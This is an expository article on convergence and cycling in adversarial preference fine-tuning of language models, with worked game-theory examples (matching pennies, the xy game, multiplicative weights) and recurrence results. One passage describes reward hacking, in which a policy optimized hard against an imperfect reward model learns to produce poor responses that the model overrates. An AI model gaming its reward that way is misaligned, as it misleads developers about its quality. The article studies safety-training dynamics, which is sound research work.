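# Convergence and cycling in adversarial preference fine-tuning of language models

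## Preference fine-tuning and the games it can contain

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons in which a person, or another model in place of a person, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. It usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and fine-tuning on good sample answers. In the standard version, the language model is the only learner. Some newer versions add an opponent, such as a second model that writes harmful requests and improves as the first model learns to handle them. With two learners, training may converge, or it may cycle and produce a good result only on average over the whole run. Game theory and the theory of online learning predict which of these happens, at least in small and well-behaved cases.

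### From comparisons to a loss function

A language model can be treated as a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers take a model that already imitates good answers, sample two responses to each prompt, and ask human labelers which they prefer. Each choice gives a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.

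A comparison shows which response is better but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, supplies the missing scale. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

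Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Because each response gets a single score, the model cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a population can have such preferences even if no single member does.

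A reward model is a neural network that estimates the hidden score. Developers typically build it from a copy of the language model, with an extra layer that outputs one number, and fit it by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which is small when the preferred response gets the higher score. They then freeze the reward model and use reinforcement learning to train the policy on a second objective, expected reward minus beta times KL:

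$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the policy matches the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model that training started from, and grows as the two diverge. The penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward model can score accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) still treat this loss and objective as the conventional recipe, with a choice of reinforcement-learning algorithms to carry it out.

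The penalized objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, write $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, the objective is highest when the KL term is zero, which means $\pi = \pi_r$. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher. The optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$.

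Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can afford to compute $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting into the reward-model loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

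$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This method needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Each gradient step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 because the policy initially equals the reference policy. Once the policy's implied score for the preferred response is two points higher than for the rejected one, the pair's weight falls to 0.12.

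### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single function $f(x,y)$ describes the outcome for both. One player, called the policy here, picks $x$ and loses $f(x,y)$, while the other, called the adversary, picks $y$ and gains that amount.

The smallest useful example is matching pennies. Each player shows one side of a coin. If the sides match, the policy wins a penny, and otherwise the adversary does. The policy's losses are:

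| | Adversary shows heads | Adversary shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy shows heads** | −1 | 1 |
| **Policy shows tails** | 1 | −1 |

A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the other player. If the adversary shows heads, the policy's best response is heads. The adversary's best response to heads is tails, and the policy's best response to tails is tails. The adversary then does best by returning to heads, and the cycle repeats, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

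Now let the players randomize. If the policy shows heads with probability $p$ and the adversary with probability $q$, the policy's expected loss is $f(p,q) = -(2p-1)(2q-1)$. A policy with $p = 0.8$ is exploitable, since an adversary that always shows tails takes 0.6 pennies a round from it. At $p = 0.5$ the adversary can gain nothing whatever it does, and the same holds the other way round at $q = 0.5$. That pair is a Nash equilibrium: neither player gains by changing alone. In a zero-sum game this is the same thing as a saddle point, a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ with

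$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(x, y^*) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

The payoff at the saddle point is the value of the game, here zero.

Whether a saddle point exists depends on whether it matters who moves first. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so $\min_x \max_y f \ge \max_y \min_x f$ always holds. In matching pennies without randomization, a policy loses a penny if it shows its coin first and wins a penny if it shows it second, which is the largest difference possible. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order doesn't matter. John von Neumann proved the original in 1928 for finite games with randomized play. Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook on learning from sequences of losses, gives a more general version. It requires each player's set of choices to be convex and compact (roughly, without holes, dents or missing edges). It also requires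 $f$ to be continuous with bounded slopes, convex in the minimizer's choice and concave in the maximizer's. Under these conditions the two sides are equal and a saddle point exists. Matching pennies meets them once the players randomize, because the two coin faces don't form a convex set but the probabilities from 0 to 1 do, and the expected loss is linear in each player's probability, so it is both convex and concave.

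A game may have no saddle point if one of the theorem's conditions fails. Orabona gives the example $f(x,y) = (x-y)^2$ with $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, which is convex in $y$ where the theorem requires it to be concave. If the minimizer moves first, its best choice is $x = 0$, the maximizer then picks either endpoint, and $f$ equals 1. If the minimizer moves second, it copies $y$ and $f$ equals 0. Because these values differ, there is no saddle point for a training method to converge to. The same problem can arise for language models, because training changes the weights of a neural network. The expected payoff may well be linear in the probabilities that a policy assigns to responses, but it is not convex or concave in the weights that produce those probabilities.

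The duality gap measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x', y') = \max_y f(x', y) - \min_x f(x, y').$$

The duality gap is never negative, and it is zero only at a saddle point. In matching pennies it equals $|2p-1| + |2q-1|$. When $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, the expected loss is 0, which is the value of the game, but the gap is 0.6 because the adversary could win more often by switching to tails. A training loss that matches the value of the game is therefore no evidence that the players have reached an equilibrium. The gap is hard to measure in a language model because it requires computing best responses. Training a fresh adversary against the frozen policy gives only a lower bound, since a better adversary might exist.

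### Three kinds of adversary, and training with none

Adversarial methods of preference fine-tuning share a common form, in which training minimizes over the policy and maximizes over the adversary:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{a}\ F(\pi, a).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $a$ is whatever the adversary controls, and $F$ is the policy's loss, often with a KL penalty added.

**Group weights.** Ordinary DPO fits the average labeler and can serve a minority badly. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GR-DPO, a game in which the policy chooses its response probabilities and the adversary chooses weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, which sum to one, over $K$ groups of labelers. The policy minimizes the weighted sum of the groups' DPO losses, $\sum_g \alpha_g \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi; \mathcal{D}_g)$, where $\mathcal{D}_g$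 holds the comparisons from group $g$. The adversary maximizes the same sum, so the game is exactly zero-sum. If two groups have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the second, so the policy is in effect minimizing the loss of the worst-served group. Matching pennies is a toy version in which the policy chooses between short and long answers, as heads and tails, and the adversary chooses between a group that likes short answers and one that likes long ones. Ramesh and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when training adjusts only a final linear layer and the reference policy is uniform, because the loss is then convex in the parameters.

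In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an attacker chooses a prompt, and a defender, the policy that the developers want to make safe, sees the prompt and chooses a response. A reward model gives the defender a score between −1 and 1, and the attacker receives the negative of that score, so the game is zero-sum. If a plain refusal earns zero, the defender can always secure at least zero by refusing. At an equilibrium, then, no prompt can draw a response with a negative score, because the attacker would switch to that prompt and the defender would do better by refusing. This guarantee covers only what the reward model counts as unsafe. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) disputes the zero-sum description, arguing that the aims of attackers and defenders are not exact opposites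 and that, for example, a useful attacker should also be penalized for trivial prompts.

**An adversarial reward model.** Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself the opponent. The policy chooses responses that score highly, and the reward model chooses its scores so as to rate those responses low. The policy receives, and the reward model tries to minimize,

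$$V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_R(r),$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the policy's average score under $r$ and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. The last term penalizes the reward model for contradicting the human comparisons. Without it, the reward model could mark the policy down regardless of what people preferred.

Liu et al. and Xu et al. both write their objectives in terms of the policy's gain, with the minimum over the opponent on the outside. Flipping the sign and swapping the order of the minimum and maximum gives the common form. The swap does not change the game's value when a saddle point exists.

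Ordinary RLHF has no adversary in this sense. With the reward model frozen, the maximum over $a$ drops out, and the policy moves towards a fixed target, the $\pi_r$ of the closed-form solution. DPO is also a one-player problem, since its dataset stays fixed. Training can still fail through reward hacking: a reward model fitted to limited data overrates some poor responses, and a policy optimized hard against it will learn to produce them. The policy then converges to a bad solution, but it doesn't cycle, because there is no opponent reacting to it.

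The distinction between one-player optimization and a game is less clear when developers repeat the procedure. They collect new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, refit the reward model, and train the policy again. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this loop as a game between a player that fits the reward model to all the data so far and a policy player that finds the reward model's biggest exploitable error. On this view, much nominally one-player training has a second player that updates slowly, though each round on its own is still ordinary optimization.

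### The last iterate and the average iterate

Players in these games learn over many rounds, and regret is the usual measure of how well they do. After $T$ rounds, the policy's regret is its accumulated loss minus that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t, y_t) - \min_{x} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x, y_t).$$

The adversary's regret is defined the same way, with the signs reversed. A learning method is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. This guarantee is limited because regret compares the method only with fixed strategies.

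The last iterate is the strategy a player holds at the final step. The average iterate is the average of the strategies from all the steps. The two can differ completely. Suppose both players of matching pennies begin with heads, and each then plays the best response to the other's previous move:

| Round | Policy | Adversary | Policy's loss | Gap of current pair | Gap of average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
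| 1 | heads | heads | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | tails | tails | −1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | tails | heads | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Round 5 repeats round 1. After four rounds the policy has lost nothing overall, and neither constant heads nor constant tails would have done better, so its regret is zero, as is the adversary's. Each player has shown heads half the time, so the average pair is the equilibrium. The average pair's gap rises to 0.4 in round 5 but shrinks towards zero over a long run. In every round, however, the current pair has the largest gap the game allows. Best-responding to the last move happens to do well in this game, but it is not a no-regret method in general.

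*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) compares the gap of the average iterate, the gap of the last iterate, and the smallest gap so far. In the matching pennies run, the smallest gap also stays at 2, so searching the saved strategies for a good one would not help.

The oldest guarantees are for the average iterate, the average of the strategies played over all rounds. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) credits Freund and Schapire (1999) with showing that the players' combined regret controls how fast this average approaches equilibrium. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, the average iterate's gap from equilibrium shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The result gives no such bound for the last iterate, the strategy played in the final round. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence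 Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), researchers have gradually shifted their attention to the last iterate in recent years, largely because applications require it.

The case for the last iterate is especially strong for language models, because a laboratory normally deploys one final model. Serving the average policy exactly would require keeping the model from every step and drawing one at random for each response. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call the storage and computation this requires prohibitive. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 16 gigabytes, so a thousand saved steps take up 16 terabytes. Deploying only the last iterate requires no extra storage or computation, but in the pennies run that iterate always shows tails, so it loses every time to an opponent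 who shows heads.

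## Why the average converges while current play circles

In the matching pennies run, the average pair of strategies reached equilibrium while the current pair remained maximally exploitable. The average converges because of the theorem that links it to the players' combined regret. The proof is only a few lines long and also shows why the theorem guarantees nothing about the final model.

### From regret to equilibrium

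Suppose a policy and an adversary play $T$ rounds of a game whose payoff $f(x,y)$ is convex in the policy's choice and concave in the adversary's. Write $R_1$ for the policy's regret. The adversary's, with the signs reversed, is

$$R_2 = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^T f(x_t,y) - \sum_{t=1}^T f(x_t,y_t).$$

When we add the two, the payoffs of actual play cancel:

$$R_1 + R_2 = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^T f(x_t,y) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^T f(x,y_t).$$

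Now let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the average strategies. Convexity gives $f(\bar x, y) \le \frac1T\sum_t f(x_t,y)$ for every $y$, and concavity gives $f(x,\bar y) \ge \frac1T\sum_t f(x,y_t)$ for every $x$. Dividing the sum of regrets by $T$ and substituting yields

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x, \bar y) \le \frac{R_1 + R_2}{T}.$$

If $f$ is linear in each player's choice, as in matching pennies with randomized play, the inequality becomes an equality. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) uses this equality to turn regret bounds directly into convergence rates.

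How fast the gap shrinks depends on the learning method. Multiplicative weights raises the probability of options that have just done well by multiplying each probability by $e^{\eta \cdot \text{payoff}}$ and rescaling, where the step size $\eta$ sets how strongly it reacts. With $d$ options and payoffs between −1 and 1, Orabona gives a regret bound of $\frac{\ln d}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}$ over $T$ rounds. The first term is large when $\eta$ is so small that the method learns slowly, and the second is large when $\eta$ is so big that it overreacts. The bound is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln d / T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2T\ln d}$. In matching pennies this puts the average pair's gap at most about $2.35/\sqrt{T}$, so about 555 rounds are enough for a gap of 0.1 and about 55,000 for a gap of 0.01.

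The regret bound depends on the number of options, $d$, only through its logarithm. A policy that chooses among all 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $\ln d \approx 1{,}151$, so its regret bound is only about 41 times the bound for a choice between two options. The theorem cannot be applied to a language model because nobody can store or update each response's probability separately.

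The usual guarantee also requires a step size that shrinks over time or that the designer tunes to a known number of rounds. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves that gradient descent in small games needs neither, and that its average can converge to equilibrium with a fixed step size.

Nothing in the proof restrains the current strategies. To control those, we would need to add up their gaps round by round:

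$$\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{Gap}(x_t,y_t) = \sum_{t=1}^T \Big(\max_y f(x_t,y) - \min_x f(x,y_t)\Big).$$

Here the maximum and minimum are inside the sum, so each player is compared with the best response to the opponent's play in that round, which changes every round. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (2025) writes this total as the players' regret against a moving target. In the four rounds of matching pennies, both players' ordinary regrets were zero, but their combined regret against the moving target was 8 pennies, the maximum possible.

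### Circling on the payoff xy

The simplest game in which gradient methods circle has payoff $f(x,y) = xy$, where the policy chooses $x$ to minimize the product and the adversary chooses $y$ to maximize it. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$. If $x$ is positive, the adversary raises $y$. Once $y$ is positive, the policy lowers $x$ past zero, and then the adversary lowers $y$. The players circle the equilibrium even though each always responds sensibly to the other.

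Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent updates both numbers from the same old pair:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows at every step, whatever the starting point. With $\eta = 0.1$, the pair rotates about 0.0997 radians per step, so a full turn takes about 63 steps. Each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about $1.01^{31.5}$, an increase of about 37%. After a thousand steps, the players are about 145 times as far from equilibrium as at the start.

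Smaller steps slow the outward drift but do not reverse it. At $\eta = 0.05$, a turn takes about 126 steps and the radius grows by 17%. The radius grows because each finite step follows the tangent to the circle and so lands outside it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the growth disappears and the players follow a perfect circle. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) compares this motion to a weight on a frictionless spring. One player's strategy corresponds to the weight's position, the other's to its momentum, and the squared distance from equilibrium to its energy, which stays constant.

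The average behaves differently, and in this game we can compute it exactly. Since $y_{t+1} - y_t = \eta x_t$, adding up the updates gives

$$\bar x = \frac{y_{\text{end}} - y_{\text{start}}}{\eta T}.$$

For a given step size and run length, the policy's average depends only on how far the adversary ends up from its starting point. If the players moved in a circle, that distance could never exceed the diameter, and the average would shrink towards zero like $1/T$. However, simultaneous updates with a fixed step spiral outwards, and on an unbounded game the average eventually does too. Using a smaller step for a longer run limits this growth. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, the radius grows by a factor of at most about 1.65 over the run, and the average is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the textbook rate. After 10,000 steps at $\eta = 0.01$, the distance from each player's average to equilibrium is at most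 3% of the starting distance, though the last iterate is 65% further away than it started.

Bounding the players' choices keeps the spiral from growing without limit but doesn't make it settle. Orabona gives an example with the payoff $(x-5)(y-5)$, both choices confined between −10 and 10, and a step size of $1/\sqrt{t}$. The average of the iterates converges to the equilibrium at $(5,5)$, but the iterates themselves never converge, even though the steps become arbitrarily small.

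### Taking turns

Developers often update one network and then the other, which saves them from keeping a copy of the old weights. On the payoff $xy$ the adversary then responds to the policy's new value:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}.$$

The change is small, but it removes the outward drift. A few lines of algebra show that

$$x_t^2 + y_t^2 - \eta x_t y_t$$

stays exactly the same at every step. For $\eta < 2$, the points with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse, and the players stay on it forever. At $\eta = 0.1$ the ellipse is only about 5% longer than it is wide, and one trip round it still takes about 63 steps. The pair gets no further from equilibrium over a thousand steps, and no closer.

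Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved the general version for payoffs $x^\top A y$ without limits on the players' choices. Orbits stay bounded as long as the geometric mean of the two step sizes is below $2/\|A\|$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which the payoff matrix can stretch a vector, and they stay away from the equilibrium unless they start there. Bailey and colleagues also show that alternating updates preserve volume, so a cloud of nearby starting points may stretch and bend but keeps its total size. Simultaneous updates on $xy$ multiply the cloud's area by $1+\eta^2$ at each step.

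The average converges faster when the orbit is bounded, because the same sum of updates now has a bounded numerator and a fixed $\eta$ in the denominator. At $\eta = 0.1$, 10,000 alternating steps reduce the average's distance from equilibrium to at most about 0.2% of the starting distance, compared with the 3% guaranteed for simultaneous steps at the smaller step size they need. Bailey (2021), in *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games*, proves the $1/T$ rate for networks of many players, again without limits on their choices.

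The proof is much harder when the players' choices are constrained, because a player's probabilities can reach zero. Poker solvers had used alternating updates as a numerical trick for years before anyone could show that alternation helped gradient steps in such games. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average converges at a rate of $1/T$ when the game has an equilibrium that gives every option a positive probability. Its numerical search for the worst possible game suggests that simultaneous updates can guarantee no better than $1/\sqrt{T}$.

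All these rates are for average play. Alternating the players' updates makes current play follow a closed loop instead of spiraling outward. Making it spiral inward requires a further change, such as optimistic updates, which extrapolate from recent gradients. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) reports that on games like this one, alternating updates converge with negative momentum but not with zero or positive momentum.

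### Multiplicative weights on matching pennies

Gradient steps on $xy$ don't involve probabilities, so the next example uses a policy that does. Both players of matching pennies use multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.5$. The policy starts with an 80% chance of playing heads, and the adversary starts with a 50% chance.

In round 1 the adversary shows heads and tails with equal probability, so both earn the policy the same and its probabilities don't change. The adversary expects to lose 0.6 pennies by showing heads and to win 0.6 by showing tails. It multiplies the two probabilities by $e^{-0.3}$ and $e^{0.3}$ and rescales, which lowers its chance of heads to 35%. In round 2 the policy loses 0.29 pennies on average by showing heads, so its chance of heads falls from 80% to 75%. The adversary is still responding to the policy's 80%, and its own chance of heads falls to 23%. By round 5 the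 policy's chance of heads is slightly below 50%, and it keeps falling because the adversary now shows tails 88% of the time.

| Round | Policy's chance of heads | Adversary's chance of heads | Gap of current pair | Gap of average so far | KL divergence from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
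| 14 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 1.10 |
| 19 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 1.09 | 0.20 | 1.48 |

After 19 rounds the players have completed about one full cycle, and the policy again favours heads, more strongly than at the start. Its average chance of heads is 52% and the adversary's is 58%. The gap for these average strategies is less than a fifth of the gap for the current ones. The last column, which sums the KL divergence of each player's current strategy from the even mix, never falls.

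The multiplicative weights update has the same form as the exact solution of the penalized RLHF objective, with the current policy in place of the reference policy and $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. So a developer who optimizes against the opponent's latest move and then makes the result the new reference policy is, in the idealized case, playing a round of multiplicative weights. A penalty that instead holds the policy near one fixed reference can damp the circling.

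### The recurrence theorem

In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that the behavior in these examples extends to a large family of methods called follow the regularized leader, at least when players learn in continuous time. Each player scores every option by the total payoff it would have earned so far, then plays the mix that maximizes total score minus a convex penalty $h$. An entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights, and a squared penalty gives a form of projected gradient descent. The two players may use different penalties.

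The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, in which both players use every option with positive probability. From almost every starting point, play returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began. Mathematicians call this Poincaré recurrence. The proof uses a quantity and a volume that both stay constant.

The conserved quantity is

$$G = \sum_{i}\big[h_i^*(s_i) - \langle s_i, x_i^*\rangle\big], \qquad h_i^*(s_i) = \max_{x_i}\big\{\langle s_i, x_i\rangle - h_i(x_i)\big\},$$

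where $s_i$ holds player $i$'s scores and $x_i^*$ is its equilibrium mix. For multiplicative weights, $G$ is the KL divergence of current play from equilibrium plus a constant. Its rate of change equals what each player is earning minus what its equilibrium mix would earn against the same opponent, summed over both players. Actual earnings cancel because the game is zero-sum. An interior equilibrium mix earns exactly the value of the game against any opponent, since it leaves that opponent with nothing to choose between. One player's value is the negative of the other's, so those terms cancel too, and $G$ never changes. Play that starts away from equilibrium can't reach it.

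This does not determine where on a level set of $G$ the players go, so the proof also uses volume. A player's scores change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's current mix, so a set of starting scores keeps its volume as it moves. Because $G$ confines the differences between scores to a bounded region, the set must eventually overlap one of its earlier positions. Repeating the argument with ever smaller sets proves the theorem.

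For two players with two options each, recurrence means that play follows a simple loop. With more options, the path can be far more complicated, and the theorem sets no limit on how long a return might take. In a system with many dimensions, a return could easily take longer than any training run.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also show that each player's total regret in this setting never exceeds a fixed constant, whatever the others do. This is about as good a result as possible by the usual measure of learning, yet play still cycles. A regret bound is therefore not enough to determine whether a system settles or cycles forever.

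The interior equilibrium is essential. Suppose the policy in matching pennies gets a third option, which is to hand over two pennies whatever the adversary shows. No equilibrium uses this option, so the equilibrium mix does strictly better than a policy that sometimes chooses it. $G$ therefore falls until the option's probability has gone to zero, and the players cycle in ordinary matching pennies. In general, play drops every option that appears in no equilibrium and then cycles among the rest. It converges only if there is a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves the corresponding result for a single population that plays a zero-sum game against itself. Under the continuous version of multiplicative weights, play is recurrent if and only if an interior equilibrium exists.

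Whether a preference game is expected to cycle depends on its equilibrium. If one response beats all the others against every adversary, theory predicts convergence even without a special method. Cycling requires a game in which the best policy has to keep randomizing among responses.

### What finite steps change

Training takes finite steps, so the conservation law no longer holds. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that when a game has an interior equilibrium, each round of simultaneous multiplicative weights updates moves play away from it, as measured by KL divergence. The strategies move toward the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. This happens even if the players use different step sizes or the steps shrink over time, and the result extends to the other follow-the-regularized-leader methods.

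This is consistent with the theorem about averages, because a player near the boundary can spend many rounds on almost pure heads and then many on almost pure tails, and still have an average close to even. With $\eta = 0.5$, a round of matching pennies changes the policy's log-odds of heads by at most 1. A policy that has drifted to log-odds of 10, a 99.995% chance of heads, therefore needs at least ten rounds to return to even, however badly it is losing. As the drift continues, the plateaus of nearly pure play become longer and the switches between them look more abrupt, so someone watching only one plateau could easily mistake it for convergence.

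Randomness makes a return to earlier strategies even less dependable. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies players who learn from sampled moves instead of exact expected payoffs, which is closer to how language models train. In games that have an interior equilibrium with rational probabilities, once play leaves any region of strategies that stays clear of the boundary, the expected time until it returns is infinite. The prediction that players return exactly to old strategies therefore applies to an idealized system. In a noisy, discrete system, we should expect players to swing back in the same direction, perhaps much further than before.

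### Hidden games inside neural networks

All this assumes that players adjust their probabilities directly. A neural network adjusts weights, and the payoff is neither convex nor concave in those. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied how much of the theory remains in what they call hidden bilinear games:

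$$r(\theta,\phi) = F(\theta)^\top U\, G(\phi).$$

The players choose weights $\theta$ and $\phi$, which the smooth functions $F$ and $G$ turn into strategies for an ordinary matrix game $U$. Image generation motivated this setup, with one network producing pictures and another trying to tell them from real ones. Training a language model against an attacker has the same structure, because the model's weights determine its probabilities and those probabilities determine the payoff.

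Flokas and colleagues show that gradient descent-ascent in continuous time follows a closed loop in a hidden game with two options per player. The result requires a mixed equilibrium and a starting point where each network's output responds to its weights and from which following the gradient can reach the equilibrium probabilities. A conserved energy still exists, though the mapping from weights to outputs distorts its shape. For games with more options, they prove recurrence when a separate set of weights controls each probability through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Language models don't meet that condition, because the same weights affect the probabilities of all responses.

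In the two-option game, the time averages of the outputs and payoffs reach their equilibrium values, but this isn't guaranteed for the weights. Suppose the policy's chance of heads is the sigmoid of a single weight, which is −1 half the time and 5 the other half. The chance of heads is then 27% half the time and 99% the other half, which averages to 63%. The average weight is 2, which gives heads 88% of the time, so averaging a network's weights is a different problem from averaging its outputs.

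Randomizing over saved models avoids this problem, because the regret argument above needed convexity only to replace a set of strategies by their average. If the policy draws one of its $T$ checkpoints at random for each response, and the adversary does the same, the gap of that pair of mixtures is exactly $(R_1+R_2)/T$ for any payoff. This guarantees a small gap only if both have low regret, which requires doing nearly as well as the best fixed network. On a non-convex loss, gradient descent can do much worse.

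Non-convexity also adds a failure that the simple games don't have. Flokas and colleagues construct hidden games in which training converges to a point that isn't an equilibrium, from a set of starting points too large to be a coincidence. When a network reaches a local optimum of its own output function, its gradient vanishes and it stops updating, whatever the opponent does. A run that settles may therefore have reached an equilibrium or got stuck, and only a test against a fresh opponent can help distinguish the two cases. In discrete time, the outward drift returns. With sigmoid outputs and safe starting points, the energy never decreases, so training can't reach the equilibrium unless it starts there.

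### Signs of cycling in a training run

No theorem covers the full training of a language model, so whether a run cycles has to be measured. The small games are a guide to what to look for and what to rule out. One explanation to rule out is steady progress, in which the attacker keeps finding new weaknesses and the policy repairs them without losing its earlier repairs.

| Sign | Under cycling | In an arms race with steady progress |
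|---|---|---|
| Old strategies return | yes | no |
| The players' swings are a quarter-turn apart | yes, against fixed opponents | only in current play, as a lag |
| Later checkpoints fail to beat all earlier ones | yes | no |
| The speed and size of swings depend on step size | yes | partly |
| The average beats the last iterate | yes | no |

To see whether old strategies return, one can record the policy's response probabilities on a fixed set of prompts and measure how far each checkpoint is from the others. As training continues, the distance from a given checkpoint rises and then falls again in a cycle, whereas it mostly rises in an arms race. Poorly spaced checkpoints can hide a cycle. If we saved the $xy$ run at $\eta = 0.1$ every 63 steps, for example, we would catch the players at nearly the same angle each time and see only a slow drift. Noise and outward drift can also hide a cycle,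 so the absence of a close return is only weak evidence against one.

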